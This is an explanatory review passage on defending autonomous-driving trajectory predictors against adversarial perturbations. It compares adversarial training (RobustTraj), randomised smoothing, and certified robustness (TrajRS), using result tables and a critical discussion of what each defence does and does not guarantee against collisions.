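### Adversarial training against displacement error

Cao and colleagues found that standard adversarial training works badly for predictors that draw random samples, because the randomness obscures the gradient and makes the attacks used in training too weak. Their method, RobustTraj, replaces the random draw with its most likely value when computing the attack. It also trains on clean and augmented data and adds a penalty if an attack changes the model's internal summary of the history too much.

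They tested how much each part contributes on a small version of AgentFormer, with nuScenes data and a 1 m limit. All errors are for the best of five forecasts.

| Training | Clean ADE (m) | Attacked ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| With the non-random attack | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Same, with the penalty | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| Same, with clean data added | 2.19 | 3.83 |
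| Same, with augmentation (RobustTraj) | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Nearly all the robustness comes from the better attack, and the other parts mostly recover accuracy on clean data. A weak search for attacks therefore also makes adversarial training less effective.

For the full-sized AgentFormer, training also cut the attacked ADE by about two thirds, from 8.57 m to 2.86 m, while the clean ADE rose only from 1.86 m to 1.95 m. Cao and colleagues trained a separate model for a perturbation limit half as large, 0.5 m, and its attacked ADE was 2.73 m, only 13 cm lower. The trained models may be more robust, or they may be harder to attack with gradient searches but just as easy to fool. Testing them with perturbations computed for an undefended copy, or with a search that doesn't use gradients, would help distinguish the two.

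The attacks in these tests limit only how far each position moves, so the model may have learned, in part, to discount motion that no car could perform. That is useful, but the model might be less robust against more realistic attacks than against those in the table.

In Cao and colleagues' planner test, the ordinary model led to 10 collision cases under attack and the robust model led to none. This shows that training against displacement attacks can reduce the collisions they cause. It doesn't show how the robust model would do against an attack that aims the predicted trajectory at the ego vehicle's path, which could cause a collision with a much smaller displacement error.

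### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a history several times, runs the predictor on each noisy copy and averages the forecasts. Unlike ordinary smoothing, it leaves small fluctuations in the recorded path and relies on the added noise to mask them. It can be added to a trained model without retraining. Schumann and colleagues used 20 noisy copies and compared adding noise to the positions with adding it to acceleration and steering, the second of which keeps the paths smooth. They used ADE both as the attack objective and to measure the results.

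These are their results for a perturbation limit of 1 m and the weakest of three noise levels (0.25 m), without retraining:

| Predictor and dataset | Clean ADE, before → after (m), noise on positions | Attacked ADE, before → after (m), noise on positions | Clean ADE, before → after (m), noise on controls | Attacked ADE, before → after (m), noise on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 → 0.471 | 2.057 → 2.020 | 0.473 → 0.637 | 2.057 → 2.563 |
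| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 → 0.341 | 6.335 → 2.708 | 0.116 → 0.533 | 6.335 → 4.880 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 → 1.420 | 2.952 → 2.723 | 1.169 → 1.164 | 2.952 → 1.428 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 → 1.504 | 0.747 → 1.644 | 0.537 → 0.494 | 0.747 → 0.569 |

The defence consistently improves robustness, as Schumann and colleagues conclude, but only with the right kind of noise for each model: position noise for Trajectron++ and control noise for ADAPT. With the wrong kind, the attacked error rose in two of the four cases. Even with the right kind, the gain for Trajectron++ was 57% on rounD but only 2% on L-GAP.

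The straight-line rule suggests why the gains from smoothing are so uneven. Its forecast is a linear function of the positions, so zero-mean noise averages out over enough copies. The smoothed forecast then equals the original one, and smoothing gives no protection. Smoothing can help only if small changes in the history change the forecast abruptly, as seems to be the case for Trajectron++ on rounD, where perturbations limited to 0.25 m were enough to cause most of the damage.

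Retraining Trajectron++ with control noise helped much more on rounD, where the attacked ADE at the 1 m limit fell to 1.104 m, although the clean ADE was still more than three times the original. It is unclear from the paper whether the attack accounted for the smoothing. If it was computed for the unsmoothed model, the results measure how well it transfers to the smoothed one, and an attack that also averages over noisy copies could be more effective.

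Averaging may have side effects under other objectives. Suppose a car could either wait at a junction or turn across the ego vehicle's path, and half the noisy copies produce each forecast. The average forecast has the car stopping halfway, perhaps in the ego vehicle's lane, which no individual forecast predicted. If only one copy in 20 produces a turn, the average stays close to waiting and the warning is lost. Repeating the experiment with the two collision objectives would reveal these problems, which testing with ADE alone would miss because both averages could have a lower ADE than many of the individual forecasts.

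### Certificates for the best forecast and for all forecasts

A certificate gives an upper bound that holds for every attack within a given size, so it doesn't depend on how good the search is. In TrajRS, Zhang and colleagues calculate one as follows:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error $s$, for example an ADE of 2 m.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the histories many times and run the predictor on each noisy copy.
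3. Count the copies that pass. In the first version, a copy passes if the best of 20 forecasts is within $s$ of the truth. In the second, nearly all its forecasts must be.
4. From this count, calculate a value $p$ that the true probability of passing almost certainly exceeds.
5. If $p$ is above one half, the certified radius is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

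For any perturbation of total size up to $R$, at least half of the noisy copies will still pass. The test of all forecasts used 1,000 copies and a $\sigma$ of 0.3 m. If every copy passes, $p$ is about 99.2% and $R$ is 0.73 m, which is the largest radius the test can return.

In one pedestrian scene, the predictors Trajectron++ and MID reached this maximum at every threshold from 2 m to 5 m. Two others, AgentFormer and MemoNet, could not be certified at 2 m, and at 3 m their radii were only 0.25 m and 0.17 m. Yet MemoNet had the lowest clean error of the four, 0.21 m, when only the best of 20 forecasts counted. Models that spread their forecasts widely are more likely to include both a good forecast and a bad one, so the choice between the two versions can reverse a ranking, much as the choice of attack objective can.

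Neither lateral nor longitudinal deviation can exceed the ADE, so the second version also covers both, although the experiments didn't test them. The first version covers only the best of the 20 forecasts, and it isn't known during planning which one that is.

Either version gives little information about collisions. If a pedestrian walks at 1.3 m/s and the model predicts half that speed, the ADE over the 4.8-second forecast is 1.7 m, which passes the 2 m test. But the forecast ends 3.1 m behind the pedestrian, so it could place them at the kerb when they are in the middle of a lane.

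Calculating the certificate also requires the true future, since a copy passes only if its forecasts are close to what actually happened. Developers can therefore use the certificate to compare models on recorded data, but a vehicle can't calculate it while driving. Zhang and colleagues certified Trajectron++ and AgentFormer only on pedestrians, although both models can also forecast cars.
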